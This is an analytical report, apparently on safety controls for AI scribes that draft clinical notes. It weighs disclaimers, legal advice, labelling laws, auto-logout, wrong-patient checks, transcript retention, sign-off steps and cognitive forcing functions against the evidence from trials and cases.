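The 12-point improvement on the logic questions is unlikely to carry over to drafted notes. It would be a useful gain for one line of text: if a warning raised the catch rate for missing allergies from 30% to 42%, 58 of every 100 would reach the record instead of 70. But participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice, and Bo and colleagues point out that this alone makes people think harder. A GP using a scribe doesn't write their own note first. Participants could also reject bad advice by keeping their first answer,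 whereas a GP has to notice an omission before they can correct it.

The timing is another reason for doubt. People who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, relative to the time they had spent on the question, so they seem to have become warier without checking more. Wariness may be enough for a puzzle, but finding a missing allergy takes minutes of going back through the consultation. However, a small prompt might help a GP who was at the consultation more than it helps a crowdworker facing a law school puzzle.

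In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a warning made people think AI-generated text was less accurate when it contained hallucinations, but not when it was genuine. This is encouraging, because a common worry about general warnings is that they make people distrust everything equally. But the warning didn't affect whether participants would share the text.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end in plain type, at the end in bold, or not at all. Respondents rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages ran from 3.12, for passages with no disclaimer, to 3.40, and placement had no statistically significant effect. Because respondents reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, their ratings are poor evidence of whether warnings work.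 Hospitals should be equally careful with staff surveys that ask whether a disclaimer makes clinicians check more.

Todkar also suggests that a disclaimer can backfire, because some respondents took it as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits. One said it had increased their confidence. This is plausible, and a vendor's "please check for errors" could reassure a GP in the same way, but a few written comments from a small sample can't show how common the reaction is.

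### The same sentence on every draft

Participants in all three experiments saw the warning for a few minutes, whereas a GP who signs 25 notes a day would see it more than 5,000 times a year. People stop responding to alarms that keep going off for no reason. Hospital staff know this effect, called alarm fatigue, from bedside monitors and prescribing software. Bo and colleagues expect their disclaimer to become less effective with long use for this reason, and think it would work best on new or occasional users. None of the three experiments tested this.

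The error rates make fatigue likely. Most drafts contain no major invention, and the GP tends not to notice omissions, so the warning looks to the GP like a false alarm nearly every time. It is also identical on good and bad drafts, so it doesn't help the GP choose which ones to spend the extra minutes on.

Bo and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier research, varying the warning to make it less predictable and showing it only when errors are more likely. The second seems better suited to scribes. Software could display a warning when the recording was noisy, when several people spoke, or in the first weeks after a change of model. Quality scores in the US veterans' study fell furthest in the noisy room, which gives some reason to think such warnings would appear on worse drafts. A GP who saw the warning only twice a day might still read it months later. However, nobody seems to have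 tested this with clinicians, and they might check drafts less carefully when no warning appeared.

A more precise version marks the doubtful words themselves. Bo's team tested this by colouring the words to which the chatbot had assigned a low probability. On the logic questions, people kept their own answer against wrong advice 62% of the time, up from 44%. They also switched to correct advice less often (52%, down from 66%, though this could be chance), and they rated the chatbot as less accurate and less helpful. A more basic problem for clinical notes is that colouring words can't reveal omissions, such as a missing allergy.

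A clinical safety officer could reasonably record no risk reduction in the hazard log for a standing on-screen disclaimer until an audit shows that it lowers the risk. The hospital can still display the disclaimer, since it does little harm.

### What lawyers think of "dictated with speech recognition"

Well before generative AI, many doctors who dictated their notes added a line to the signed note stating that software had transcribed it and that some errors might remain. One example that reached the Joint Commission (2022) leaves the checking to readers who weren't at the visit. It ends by asking them to "recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred".

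Readers often can't spot an error from context alone. The Joint Commission describes a woman with diabetes whose dictated discharge summary, transcribed abroad, listed 80 units of insulin instead of 8. A nurse took the dose from that summary when sending the woman's details to a rehabilitation hospital, and the overdose killed the woman. A jury awarded her family $140 million in punitive damages. Some people with diabetes need 80 units, so a reader could not have known from the sentence alone that the dose was wrong. The correct dose was in the transfer order, and a disclaimer could at most have prompted the nurse to check there.

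Lawyers and insurers nearly all advise doctors against relying on the line to protect them in court, as doctors may hope it will. Horty Springer, an American health law firm, answers a question about one such line with "No" and thinks these disclaimers probably increase a doctor's risk. It quotes a contractor that processes claims for Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, as saying that a disclaimer doesn't remove the signer's responsibility for the record. Beaumont, an American health system, warns its doctors that the line gives them no legal protection and draws attention to possible errors. AAPC, which trains medical coders, reports a similar warning from Jeffery Woods of the malpractice insurer SVMIC, who adds that patients may take the line as a sign of indifferent care.

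The argument behind this advice is that a doctor who signs a note confirms that it is accurate and complete, so a disclaimer is unnecessary if the doctor read the note properly. If the doctor didn't, a patient's lawyer can present the disclaimer as an admission that the doctor knew the note might be wrong and was too busy to check.

The advice about disclaimers is firm, but there is little evidence of how courts respond to them. Horty Springer cites no judgment that was decided on the basis of a disclaimer, and supports its point about juries with a message board post whose writer had phoned some lawyers. Healthcare Dive reports that no malpractice case involving an AI scribe is public yet, though such cases take years to surface. Still, nobody in the field seems to argue that a disclaimer protects the signer.

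An older label, "dictated but not read", is more useful to readers than a general warning because it appears only on some reports and describes the particular report it is on. Some Canadian doctors put it on transcribed reports so that other clinicians don't have to wait for them. *Dictated but not read* (2016), from the CMPA, the association that defends Canadian doctors in legal disputes, accepts that the label alerts readers that the author hasn't checked the transcription. It advises readers to contact the author if an error could have serious consequences or if an entry is ambiguous.

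CMPA tells doctors to avoid issuing unread reports where they can, and to review any they do issue at the first opportunity. A court could hold the author to a high standard because colleagues would rely on the report, and it probably wouldn't accept convenience as an excuse for not reading it. A doctor who acted on a report they knew was unchecked might also be sued. Labelling a report as unread therefore doesn't remove the author's liability, and may create some for the reader.

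### A signed note that nobody read

Suppose the GP in the invented consultation signs the draft without reading it, and the draft leaves out the woman's aspirin rash. The software has printed "AI drafted this note and it may contain errors" at the bottom.

The disclaimer has already failed to make the GP check the draft. The cardiologist who receives the note sees a signature, which normally means that a doctor has checked the text, and a disclaimer that appears on every note from that practice. If the cardiologist asks about allergies, it will probably be as a routine question. Even a cardiologist who takes the warning seriously has no entry to query, because the note doesn't mention the rash. Every such omission in a draft that nobody reads therefore reaches the record, with or without a disclaimer.

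A truthful label would have to read "not yet reviewed", as with the Canadian reports. That would give the cardiologist a reason to ring the GP. But the GP can't honestly sign a note and mark it unreviewed, so it is better to leave the note unsigned and keep it out of the record.

Standard wording can make over-reliance worse. Cumming School of Medicine's *Suggested Patient Consent Script and Documentation Statement*, a template from a Canadian medical school dated July 2026, includes a ready-made line for the note recording that the clinician "reviewed and edited the final note for accuracy and completeness". A clinician who has done so can truthfully use it, but if a practice builds the line into its note template, it will also appear on drafts nobody opened. A cardiologist who later reads such a note would then have more reason to trust it, even though no one had checked it. The practice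 would also have evidence that the statement was false, since the record system logs when a clinician opened and signed the draft. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a guide to AI scribes for staff at a Texas university, lists logs that show rapid sign-off among the compliance risks.

Automatically inserted consent statements are already the subject of a lawsuit. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports a proposed class action in San Diego over the scribe Abridge. The complaint alleges that the software automatically wrote in patients' notes that they had been told about the recording and had consented, when they hadn't. The man who brought the case found out by reading his own notes. Sharp declined to comment, and the allegations remain unproven. If they are true, a clinician who read the draft would have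 had a good chance of noticing that it described a conversation that never took place.

An unread draft can also mislead several readers. *I'm not worried about it*, Harney's article for the indemnifier Dental Protection, describes a dentist who found a suspicious patch on a heavy smoker's tongue. The patient joked that he was invincible, and the scribe recorded him as "confident no cause for worry". An assistant then switched the scribe off before the dentist explained that the patch might be cancer. At the end of the day the dentist had the scribe write the referral letter from its own notes and sent it without noticing that it was marked routine. She did not read the letter until almost three months later. The patch had grown by the time a specialist saw the man, and the hospital's cancer team read in the file that nobody had been particularly concerned.

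Harney concludes that the most dangerous errors are those that read like competent clinical reasoning, and adds that "The AI wrote it" isn't currently a defence. A disclaimer on the referral letter would probably not have changed how the specialist's office handled it, because the letter was coherent and a routine referral for a long-standing patch is ordinary.

### What patients are told

Patients can learn that AI is being used from a notice before the visit, which is mostly about the recording, or from a label on a message. The notice can also affect what ends up in the record. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) discusses a hypothetical patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms, but doesn't want the question recorded. The patient gives in to pressure to accept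 the scribe and then doesn't raise the subject. The draft note would match the conversation but lack the most important fact. A notice therefore helps only if refusing is a real option.

They doubt that American informed consent law requires doctors to disclose an AI scribe, since that law applies to treatments. They want clinics to give patients easy access to their AI-drafted notes and explain how to correct them, without making patients feel responsible for catching errors.

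Rhode Island was the first US state with a law aimed specifically at ambient scribes, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. Providers there must tell patients about the scribe, offer a way to opt out, and review the documentation for accuracy. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) dates the act to 22 June 2026. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* reports that Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before recording starts.

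California's AB 3030, in effect since 1 January 2025 according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*, covers messages to patients, not clinical notes. When a clinic uses generative AI to write or speak to a patient about clinical information, it must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a person. According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the disclaimer must appear at the start of an email, throughout an online chat or video, and at both the start and end of an audio message. The state medical board has jurisdiction over doctors who break the rule.

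California's disclaimer requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. Rhode Island requires both a notice and a review, though for a different kind of document.

A warning label and clinician review do not protect patients equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic's AI writes 100 messages containing a serious error. If nobody reviews them, all 100 go out with a label and a contact number. If clinicians review them and catch 30, the other 70 go out with no label. The label would do as well as review if it led 30 of the 100 patients to question the error in time. Patients can spot only some kinds of error, so review probably protects them better for most messages. But its advantage is smaller than the exemption for reviewed messages implies, and if clinicians approve messages without reading them, patients get neither protection.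 Metnick, a health lawyer, reports the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and urges providers to keep review from becoming a rubber stamp.

The California rule keeps the label informative by requiring it only on messages that nobody has reviewed. If every message carried the label, patients would see it constantly and could not tell which ones had not been reviewed. The rule's weakness is that patients cannot know whether an unlabeled message was really read.

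### Labels for tracing errors

The best case for disclaimers is that later readers of a record may need to know which parts a machine wrote, more than that disclaimers make the signing clinician more careful. Some of those readers are now language models. For *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added AI-written diagnoses that the evidence didn't support, worded as possibilities, to old hospital records and had language models summarise them. When a clinician checked 24 pairs of summaries, ten of the additions had carried through, and standard quality measures didn't reveal the problem. The test was imperfect, since the clinician thought that only 14 of the 24 additions were truly unjustified. The study didn't test labels, but a label showing that an AI scribe first wrote a doubtful diagnosis would help someone trace where it came from.

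Labels are even more useful when a supplier's update introduces errors. If a release starts omitting allergies, the hospital has to find every note that release drafted, and it can do so in minutes if each note is labelled with the tool's name, version and date. Consent records would give a partial list, because recording a patient's agreement or refusal also records whether a scribe was used (Bradfield and Mahar, 2025, *Is AI A-OK?*), but they don't usually show the version.

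In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Shah, a lawyer, recommends putting only clinician-reviewed content in the medical record and keeping system logs and confidence scores in a separate repository. This works for investigators, who can request the logs, but not for a pharmacist with a question about a dose, who can't. Putting a short line in the note and the details in the log would serve both.

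The line should also state facts, such as "Drafted by scribe X, version 4.2, signed by Dr Y at 11.42". It contains no request to excuse errors, so the lawyers' objection to speech-recognition disclaimers mostly doesn't apply. Software can fill it in from its own logs without taking up anyone's attention, and the line doesn't imply a review that may not have happened. If version 4.2 later turns out to be faulty, the hospital can find the affected notes and contact the patients, starting with those who have since had a new prescription.

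## Auto-logout and patient-identity checks

Auto-logout protects a screen that a clinician has walked away from better than a disclaimer, which works only if somebody reads it, because auto-logout needs no one's attention. It is much harder to justify as a guard against over-reliance.

Part of the confusion is that an ambient scribe can have at least four timers, and people may call any of them a timeout.

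| Timer | What it ends | Hazard it addresses | What the timer itself can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session timeout (auto-logout) | A user's access, after a period of inactivity | A colleague reads, edits or signs drafts in someone else's open session | Lost edits; staff finding ways to stay logged in |
| Automatic recording stop | The recording, after a silence or a maximum length | The scribe merges two patients into one note | A note that lacks the end of the consultation |
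| Draft expiry | The period in which a clinician can sign a draft | A clinician signs a stale draft days later | Hurried signing before the deadline, or no note at all |
| Deletion of audio and transcript | The stored source of the note | A privacy breach | Nobody can compare the note with the conversation |

### Recordings that run on and drafts that go stale

If a GP forgets to stop the AI scribe when a woman with a tight chest leaves and a man with a cough sits down, speaker labelling may mark both voices as "patient". The model then combines their symptoms and family histories in one note. A timer that stops the recording after a few minutes of silence won't help if the man comes straight in, and it may stop the recording too early, for example while the GP is listening to the woman's heart. A maximum length prevents a recording from running all afternoon, but it also cuts off long, complicated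 consultations.

Stopping a scribe too early can do as much harm as stopping it too late. In Harney's dental case, an assistant switched the scribe off before the dentist mentioned cancer, and a timer could have done the same. A better trigger is the GP opening another patient's record, but the scribe can detect that only if it is connected to the record system. A timer also can't keep out talk about other patients during a consultation, such as the nurse's question about someone else's chemotherapy that ended up in a draft at Irvine. There seem to be no published figures on how often scribes combine two patients' information.

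A draft can also become outdated before it is signed. If the GP signs the woman's draft a week late, the ECG result may have come back and a colleague may have changed her treatment, but the note will still describe the old plan. The GP will also remember less of what she said. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to check notes every time they use a scribe, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", but leaves them to decide how long that is.

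A hospital that sets its own deadline has to decide what happens to drafts that miss it. If the software deletes the draft, the GP has to write the note from a week-old memory and could easily omit more than the AI did. If the software only sends reminders, some drafts will stay unsigned for months. A reasonable compromise is to lock the late draft until the GP has opened the transcript. But with any deadline, a GP with 15 drafts expiring at midnight has an incentive to sign them all unread. Nobody seems to have tested whether expiry makes review better or worse.

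### Session timeouts in American law

The best-known rule on auto-logout is in the US HIPAA Security Rule, which covers electronic health information. Under the rule, set out in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, health organisations should have procedures that "terminate an electronic session after a predetermined time of inactivity". The rule doesn't give a number of minutes, and it classes logoff as "addressable", which means that an organisation has to adopt it where that is reasonable and appropriate. Logoff is meant to keep unauthorised users away from patient data on an unattended workstation, according to a US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) passage reprinted by the security company Ordr.

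In January 2025 HHS proposed a stricter rule, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), which keeps automatic logoff among the access controls. Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* explains that the proposal would abolish the "addressable" category, making logoff compulsory. HHS has moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) suggests that it will finalise only the less controversial parts. HHS published a new HIPAA privacy rule in November 2026, but National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* (2026) still gives July 2027 as the latest forecast for the security changes. Until then the 2003 wording on logoff remains in effect.

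All of this concerns who can open a record. A hospital can comply fully while every doctor in it signs drafts unread.

### How staff get around timeouts

Auto-logout addresses a real hazard. In *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient because a computer was still open on another patient's record. A locum using an AI scribe in a colleague's open session could likewise file a note under the wrong patient and the wrong author.

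Koppel's team interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, along with 19 security and IT specialists, and found people defeating timeouts. At one hospital, staff put polystyrene cups over the sensors that detected whether anyone was at the computer. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. Nurses hung sweaters or signs with their names on mobile computers so that they didn't have to log out. Some clinicians passed their logged-in session to the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training.

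Clinicians had reasons for these workarounds. One doctor, whose dictation system timed out after five minutes and took a minute to log back into, estimated losing nearly an hour and a half of a 14-hour day this way. That is about 90 logins, or one every nine minutes. This is one person's estimate, and the study doesn't show how common any of the workarounds is, but a hospital that gives its scribe a five-minute timeout should expect something similar.

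Auto-logout can't detect password sharing, because somebody is active at the keyboard. In the interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most staff denied sharing passwords and the researchers never saw it, but five members of the support team said that it happened. One physician imagined a busy doctor taking a phone call about a drug and telling the caller to just fix it. A doctor with 15 unsigned drafts might likewise let someone else sign them, and the log would then show a signature from a doctor who never saw the notes.

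A short timeout can also interrupt an AI scribe. The scribe lets the GP look at the patient instead of typing, so the computer may register no activity for the whole consultation, and a ten-minute timeout could end the session halfway through the history. The software should lock the screen but keep recording, and hospitals should test this before the tool goes live.

### Does a timeout make anyone read the draft?

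Auto-logout is poorly targeted as a guard against over-reliance, although having to log in again could conceivably interrupt a clinician who is clicking through drafts and bring them back to the text with fresh eyes. A GP who trusts the tool signs within seconds and never triggers the timeout. Clinicians who do trigger it have left a draft open, either because something called them away or because they are reading it.

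Auto-logout software that counts only typing and clicks can treat a clinician who is reading a draft as idle. Editing a draft can take several minutes, and a clinician may read for most of that time before changing anything. With a five-minute limit, the clinicians most likely to be logged out are those who review drafts carefully, as the hospital asked.

No published trial seems to have tested a timeout on an AI documentation tool, and the evidence for its possible effects on review is uneven:

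- **A fresh look.** There is no direct evidence. The nearest is a trial of identity checks in ordering software, and it suggests that what an interruption asks for matters a great deal.
- **Lost edits.** This depends on whether the software saves as the clinician types. The danger is that the GP corrects a missing allergy, gets logged out, and comes back to the original draft. The London man's false diabetes entry got into his record in a similar way, though a distraction was to blame there and not a timeout.
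- **Rushed review.** Koppel's dictating doctor is evidence that timeouts can eat up time, and time is what a hurried reviewer lacks. Nobody has measured whether the lost minutes come out of reading.
- **Broken recall.** Logging in takes about a minute, so the direct effect on memory must be tiny. It would matter more if an irritated GP left all the drafts until the evening.

Some evidence shows that auto-logout takes up clinicians' time and leads to workarounds, but none shows that it improves their reading of the notes. A hazard log should therefore list auto-logout as a control for sessions left open, not for errors that clinicians miss.

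### Making clinicians confirm the patient

Software can interrupt people more usefully by asking which patient they think they are dealing with. The best evidence comes from drug and test orders. Staff rarely report wrong-patient orders, so Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, looked for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten. When the team telephoned the clinicians, 170 of 223 such events (76%) turned out to be real wrong-patient orders. Four hospitals had about 5,200 of them in the year studied. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, an account by the trial's own team, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders and notes that earlier voluntary reporting had suggested about nine a year for an average hospital.

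The team then randomised 4,028 clinicians to one of three versions of the ordering software. One group saw no check. Another saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm. The third couldn't reach the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, gender and age. Across 901,776 ordering sessions, the click cut the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%) and the typing cut them by about 40% (29% to 50%).

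The gap probably arises because users soon click without thinking, just as they stop noticing a standing disclaimer, whereas typing a patient's initials and age requires them to find out who the patient is. This may also explain why logging in again does so little to make a draft safer, since a password only identifies the user.

This is a large randomised trial and its main result looks solid. However, it counted only errors that clinicians noticed and reversed within minutes, so the effect on unnoticed errors could be larger or smaller. The absolute benefit is also small. If the starting rate was 58 per 100,000 orders, typing the details prevented roughly one wrong-patient order per 4,000 orders. A shorter emergency department project, *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), found a similar fall of 35% over eight weeks.

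Limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time, another plausible identity control, had no measurable effect on wrong-patient errors. American safety bodies had recommended the limit on the sensible theory that a doctor with several records open will eventually type in the wrong one. In a trial published in 2019, Adelman's team randomised 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one open record or four. The rates were 90.7 and 88.0 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000 respectively, a difference well within chance. AHRQ, the US agency that funded the trial, accepts in *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions* that the result didn't support the recommendation. A smaller study in remote intensive care, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Association between limiting the number of open records* (2021), also found no significant reduction.

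The 2019 trial is not conclusive, because clinicians who were allowed four open records still completed two-thirds of their sessions with only one open, making the two groups more alike than the design intended. Still, the theory behind the one-record limit was at least as plausible as the theory that a timeout makes people read, and it failed in the trial.

Photographs may be a less burdensome check. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers about 2.6 million orders and links a photograph at the top of the record to significantly fewer wrong-patient orders, without taking up clinicians' time. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of such events when the record had a photograph. Neither study randomised patients.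 Those without a photograph may have arrived in more of a rush, which would itself cause mistakes, although Rzewnicki's team adjusted for several such differences.

The value of adding identity checks to a scribe depends on the setting. In the 2019 trial, about 8 in 100,000 ordering sessions in outpatient clinics were for the wrong patient, compared with about 185 on the wards. Nobody has measured how often notes are misfiled, but if the rates were the same, a GP who signs 5,000 notes a year would misfile one every two or three years, and a hospital doctor signing the same number would misfile about nine a year. Typing a patient's initials before signing therefore seems sensible on a ward and mostly a nuisance in a GP surgery. It would not catch errors in a correctly filed note, such as a missing aspirin allergy.

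### Connecting the scribe to the record

Many scribes still run in a separate window. According to *For the record*, one comparison of products found that signing in and starting took four to seven steps, and that most products required the user to copy the draft and paste it into the record. If the GP calls in the next patient and opens their record before pasting, the previous patient's note goes into the wrong record and is missing from their own.

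When an AI scribe is integrated with the record system, the GP starts it from inside the patient's record. The software attaches the patient's identity to the recording and returns the draft to the same record, so nobody has to remember whose note it is. NHS England described integration as an essential requirement in the second version of its guidance, partly because disconnected notes can end up in the wrong record, and its supplier registry lists products that offer it. Integration is a design measure, so it ranks above any timer or warning in the hierarchy of controls.

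Integration doesn't improve the text of the note, and an integrated scribe still can't detect whether the right record was open at the start. If the GP opens the wrong John Smith's record before the consultation, the scribe files the note there, and the GP no longer has the step of pasting it in, when they might have noticed the mistake. The identity check therefore needs to come when the recording starts, which is when a photograph or a typed age could help most.

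An integrated scribe can also handle the timers better. It can end the recording when the GP opens another record, keep the draft attached to the patient after a logout, and show a late draft beside anything added to the record since.

### Deleting the transcript

The last timer creates the hardest conflict. A recording of a consultation contains much more than the note, including the patient's voice, remarks about relatives, and things the clinician decided not to write down, so its theft would usually be worse. The part of NHS England's guidance for information governance staff, last edited in June 2026, therefore allows organisations to delete the audio and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate. It suggests automatic deletion where appropriate, and calls for removing copies from any temporary storage so that nobody holds them longer than necessary.

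Signing the note triggers the deletion even if the GP hasn't read it, and this removes the best evidence of whether the GP checked the note. If the woman later reports that the note omitted her allergy, the practice can only compare her memory with the GP's.

NHS England makes an exception where an organisation needs the material to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A hospital that wants to audit signed notes against recordings can therefore keep the recordings, but has to decide which ones and for how long.

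The hospital could keep every recording for a fixed period, such as 30 days. That would cover early complaints and faulty software releases noticed within the month. A version label on each note lets the hospital find the notes that a bad release drafted, but only the transcripts show which of those patients had mentioned an allergy. Thirty days would not have been enough in Harney's dental case, where the dentist didn't look at the letter again for almost three months.

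A hospital could instead keep a random sample of recordings for longer. Keeping 300 recordings out of 100,000 consultations, or 0.3%, poses a far smaller privacy risk than keeping them all, and is enough for a first estimate of how many errors reach the record. The software should choose the sample without telling the clinician, who might otherwise read those drafts more carefully. A sample is almost useless for investigating a particular complaint, because that recording was probably not kept. A hospital that can handle the extra administration should probably do both.

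Keeping recordings creates administrative work. Patients have a right to copies of any audio or transcript the organisation still holds, and once a patient asks, staff must pause its deletion. Staff must also stop using or deleting material while they consider a patient's challenge to its accuracy. If a doctor misstates a diagnosis during a recorded consultation, the hospital can leave the recording as it is, but has to mark the statement as wrong so that nobody relies on it later. These duties benefit patients, because a recording gives them evidence if they dispute a note.

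Whatever the hospital chooses, the deletion timer should start at sign-off. If it starts when the consultation ends, the transcript may be deleted before a clinician who is behind with paperwork signs the draft, and these late drafts need a transcript most.

Patients also need an accurate explanation. NHS England's suggested wording for clinicians includes a promise that the recording will be deleted once they have checked the notes, and a hospital that keeps recordings for audit can't make that promise. An accurate explanation may put some people off. *For the record* cites research in which 81.6% of patients consented to a scribe after a brief explanation, and 55.3% after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. That research didn't isolate the effect of keeping recordings, so a hospital could reasonably hope that telling patients "we keep a few recordings for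 three months to check the notes are right" would reduce consent by less.

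## Sign-off steps, source links, second checks and training

Auto-logout and identity checks help keep unauthorised people out of a record and notes out of the wrong record, but a correctly filed note can still contain a wrong dose. Hospitals use process controls, from mandatory sign-off to a second reader, to catch such errors. Some only require the clinician to do something, usually click a box, while others make checking easier or do part of it. A GP can click a box without reading the note, so a hazard log should rate click-box controls as much weaker than the others.

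### A dose that looks right

The audit by Fox and colleagues contains a good test case. A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and added that this was the full dose. The scribe's note recorded 500 mg up to four times daily, half that dose. The note looks plausible because some people do take one tablet at a time. This error would probably do no worse than leave someone in pain, but the same error with a blood thinner could be serious.

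If a GP is running late and the rest of the note is good, the available controls require the GP to do quite different things.

| Control | What it does | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off before filing | Requires an action | Seconds per note |
| Ticking off each section | Requires an action | Seconds per section |
| Entering doses before the draft appears | Makes the clinician recall the dose | Seconds per drug |
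| Links from each sentence to the transcript | Makes checking easier | Seconds per sentence checked |
| Highlighting drugs, doses or doubtful words | Makes checking easier | Very little |
| Second reader | Does part of the checking | Minutes per note, for somebody else |
| Automatic checker | Does part of the checking | Reading the flags |
| Training | Teaches clinicians where to look | Hours at the start, then refreshers |
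| Rules on when not to use the tool | Avoids the draft | Writing the note by hand |
| Re-approval after a model update | Tests a new version before clinicians rely on it | Staff time at each update |

### Sign-off and tick boxes

Mandatory sign-off keeps unsigned text from other readers only if the software hides it. Zhou, Blackley et al. (2018) mention in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* that colleagues could open some notes that stayed unsigned for weeks or months.

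The same study found that doctors sometimes signed notes with visible gaps. It covers 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software produced the first version, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and it then went to the doctor for review and signature. Where the recording was unintelligible, transcriptionists left a gap between question marks for the doctor to fill. Sixteen of the signed notes still had such gaps, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. A doctor can notice question marks without remembering the patient, so some of these doctors probably hadn't read the note. Software could easily block signing while a gap remains, which would make sign-off slightly better than a click alone.

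A wrong dose appears in the note with no question marks to flag it. One doctor in the study dictated oxycodone, a strong opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", the transcriptionist didn't restore it, and the doctor signed the note. The GP in the paracetamol case could sign a note with a wrong dose just as easily.

Section-by-section confirmation asks the clinician to tick each part of the note, such as the history, medication and plan, before signing. It is meant to make them look at each section. But a GP with 25 notes a day and six sections per note would tick 150 boxes, and the ticking would soon become as automatic as signing. The GP could then tick an entry just because it looks plausible, such as "Paracetamol 500 mg" under a medication heading. In the randomised trial of wrong-patient checks, a single confirming click was much less effective than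 typing the patient's details.

It also matters which action requires the extra click. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with a diagnostic AI, reports that acceptance of the AI's output rose by 22.9 percentage points when a confirmation step was added to overriding it. The result seems to come largely from simulated clinicians, so the number means little for real ones. Still, it is sensible to avoid requiring confirmation when a GP corrects a dose but not when the GP leaves it unchanged.

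### Steps that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes the user reason. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 American crowdworkers. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. In the forcing designs, people had to ask for the suggestion, answer before seeing it or wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away, or gave no AI help.

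When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time and chose correctly 8% of the time. With forced thinking, people followed it 48% of the time and chose correctly 27% of the time. People with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time, so forced thinking recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about as well with the forcing designs as with the plain ones.

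Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Average differences in trust and preference were small, but people who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Only people who enjoy mental effort clearly benefited from the forcing designs on the full two-part decision.

Newer results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before accepting its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, though users found it more helpful, and asking both kinds of question may have been no better or even worse. A hospital that adds more prompts, or picks the one its staff like best, could therefore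 easily end up with a less effective check.

The trials nearest to medicine are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a randomised trial using written clinical cases, found too little evidence to recommend its tool. However, the team suspected that participants hadn't properly engaged with it.

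Nobody seems to have tested forced thinking on AI-drafted notes. A compulsory 30-second wait looks unpromising, because a GP with a full inbox will use it to answer a message. Having the GP type each new drug and dose before the draft's version appears looks better. The software would then show any mismatch. In the test case, "two 500 mg tablets, four times a day" would appear beside the draft's "500 mg". This works only if the GP remembers the dose, and only for the fields the hospital chooses, but the GP has to recall the information instead of just recognising it.

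### Source links and highlighted doses

A source link lets the clinician click a sentence in the draft and see, or preferably hear, the part of the conversation it came from. This will probably work better than a warning because it makes checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. Most checks on a draft don't meet that condition because the clinician has to reconstruct part of the conversation, whereas checking with a good link takes seconds.

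A GP who clicks the source link for the paracetamol will probably see the mistake, but the dose looks right, so the GP has no particular reason to click. The link could also mislead someone in a hurry. *VERGE* (2026) describes software that extracts symptoms of early-onset bowel cancer from clinical notes and verifies its own evidence. Most of the errors its verification step caught were genuine quotations attached to the wrong finding, and few were invented. The paracetamol link would likewise lead to a real passage containing "500 mg", so a GP who only checks that the link works would be falsely reassured.

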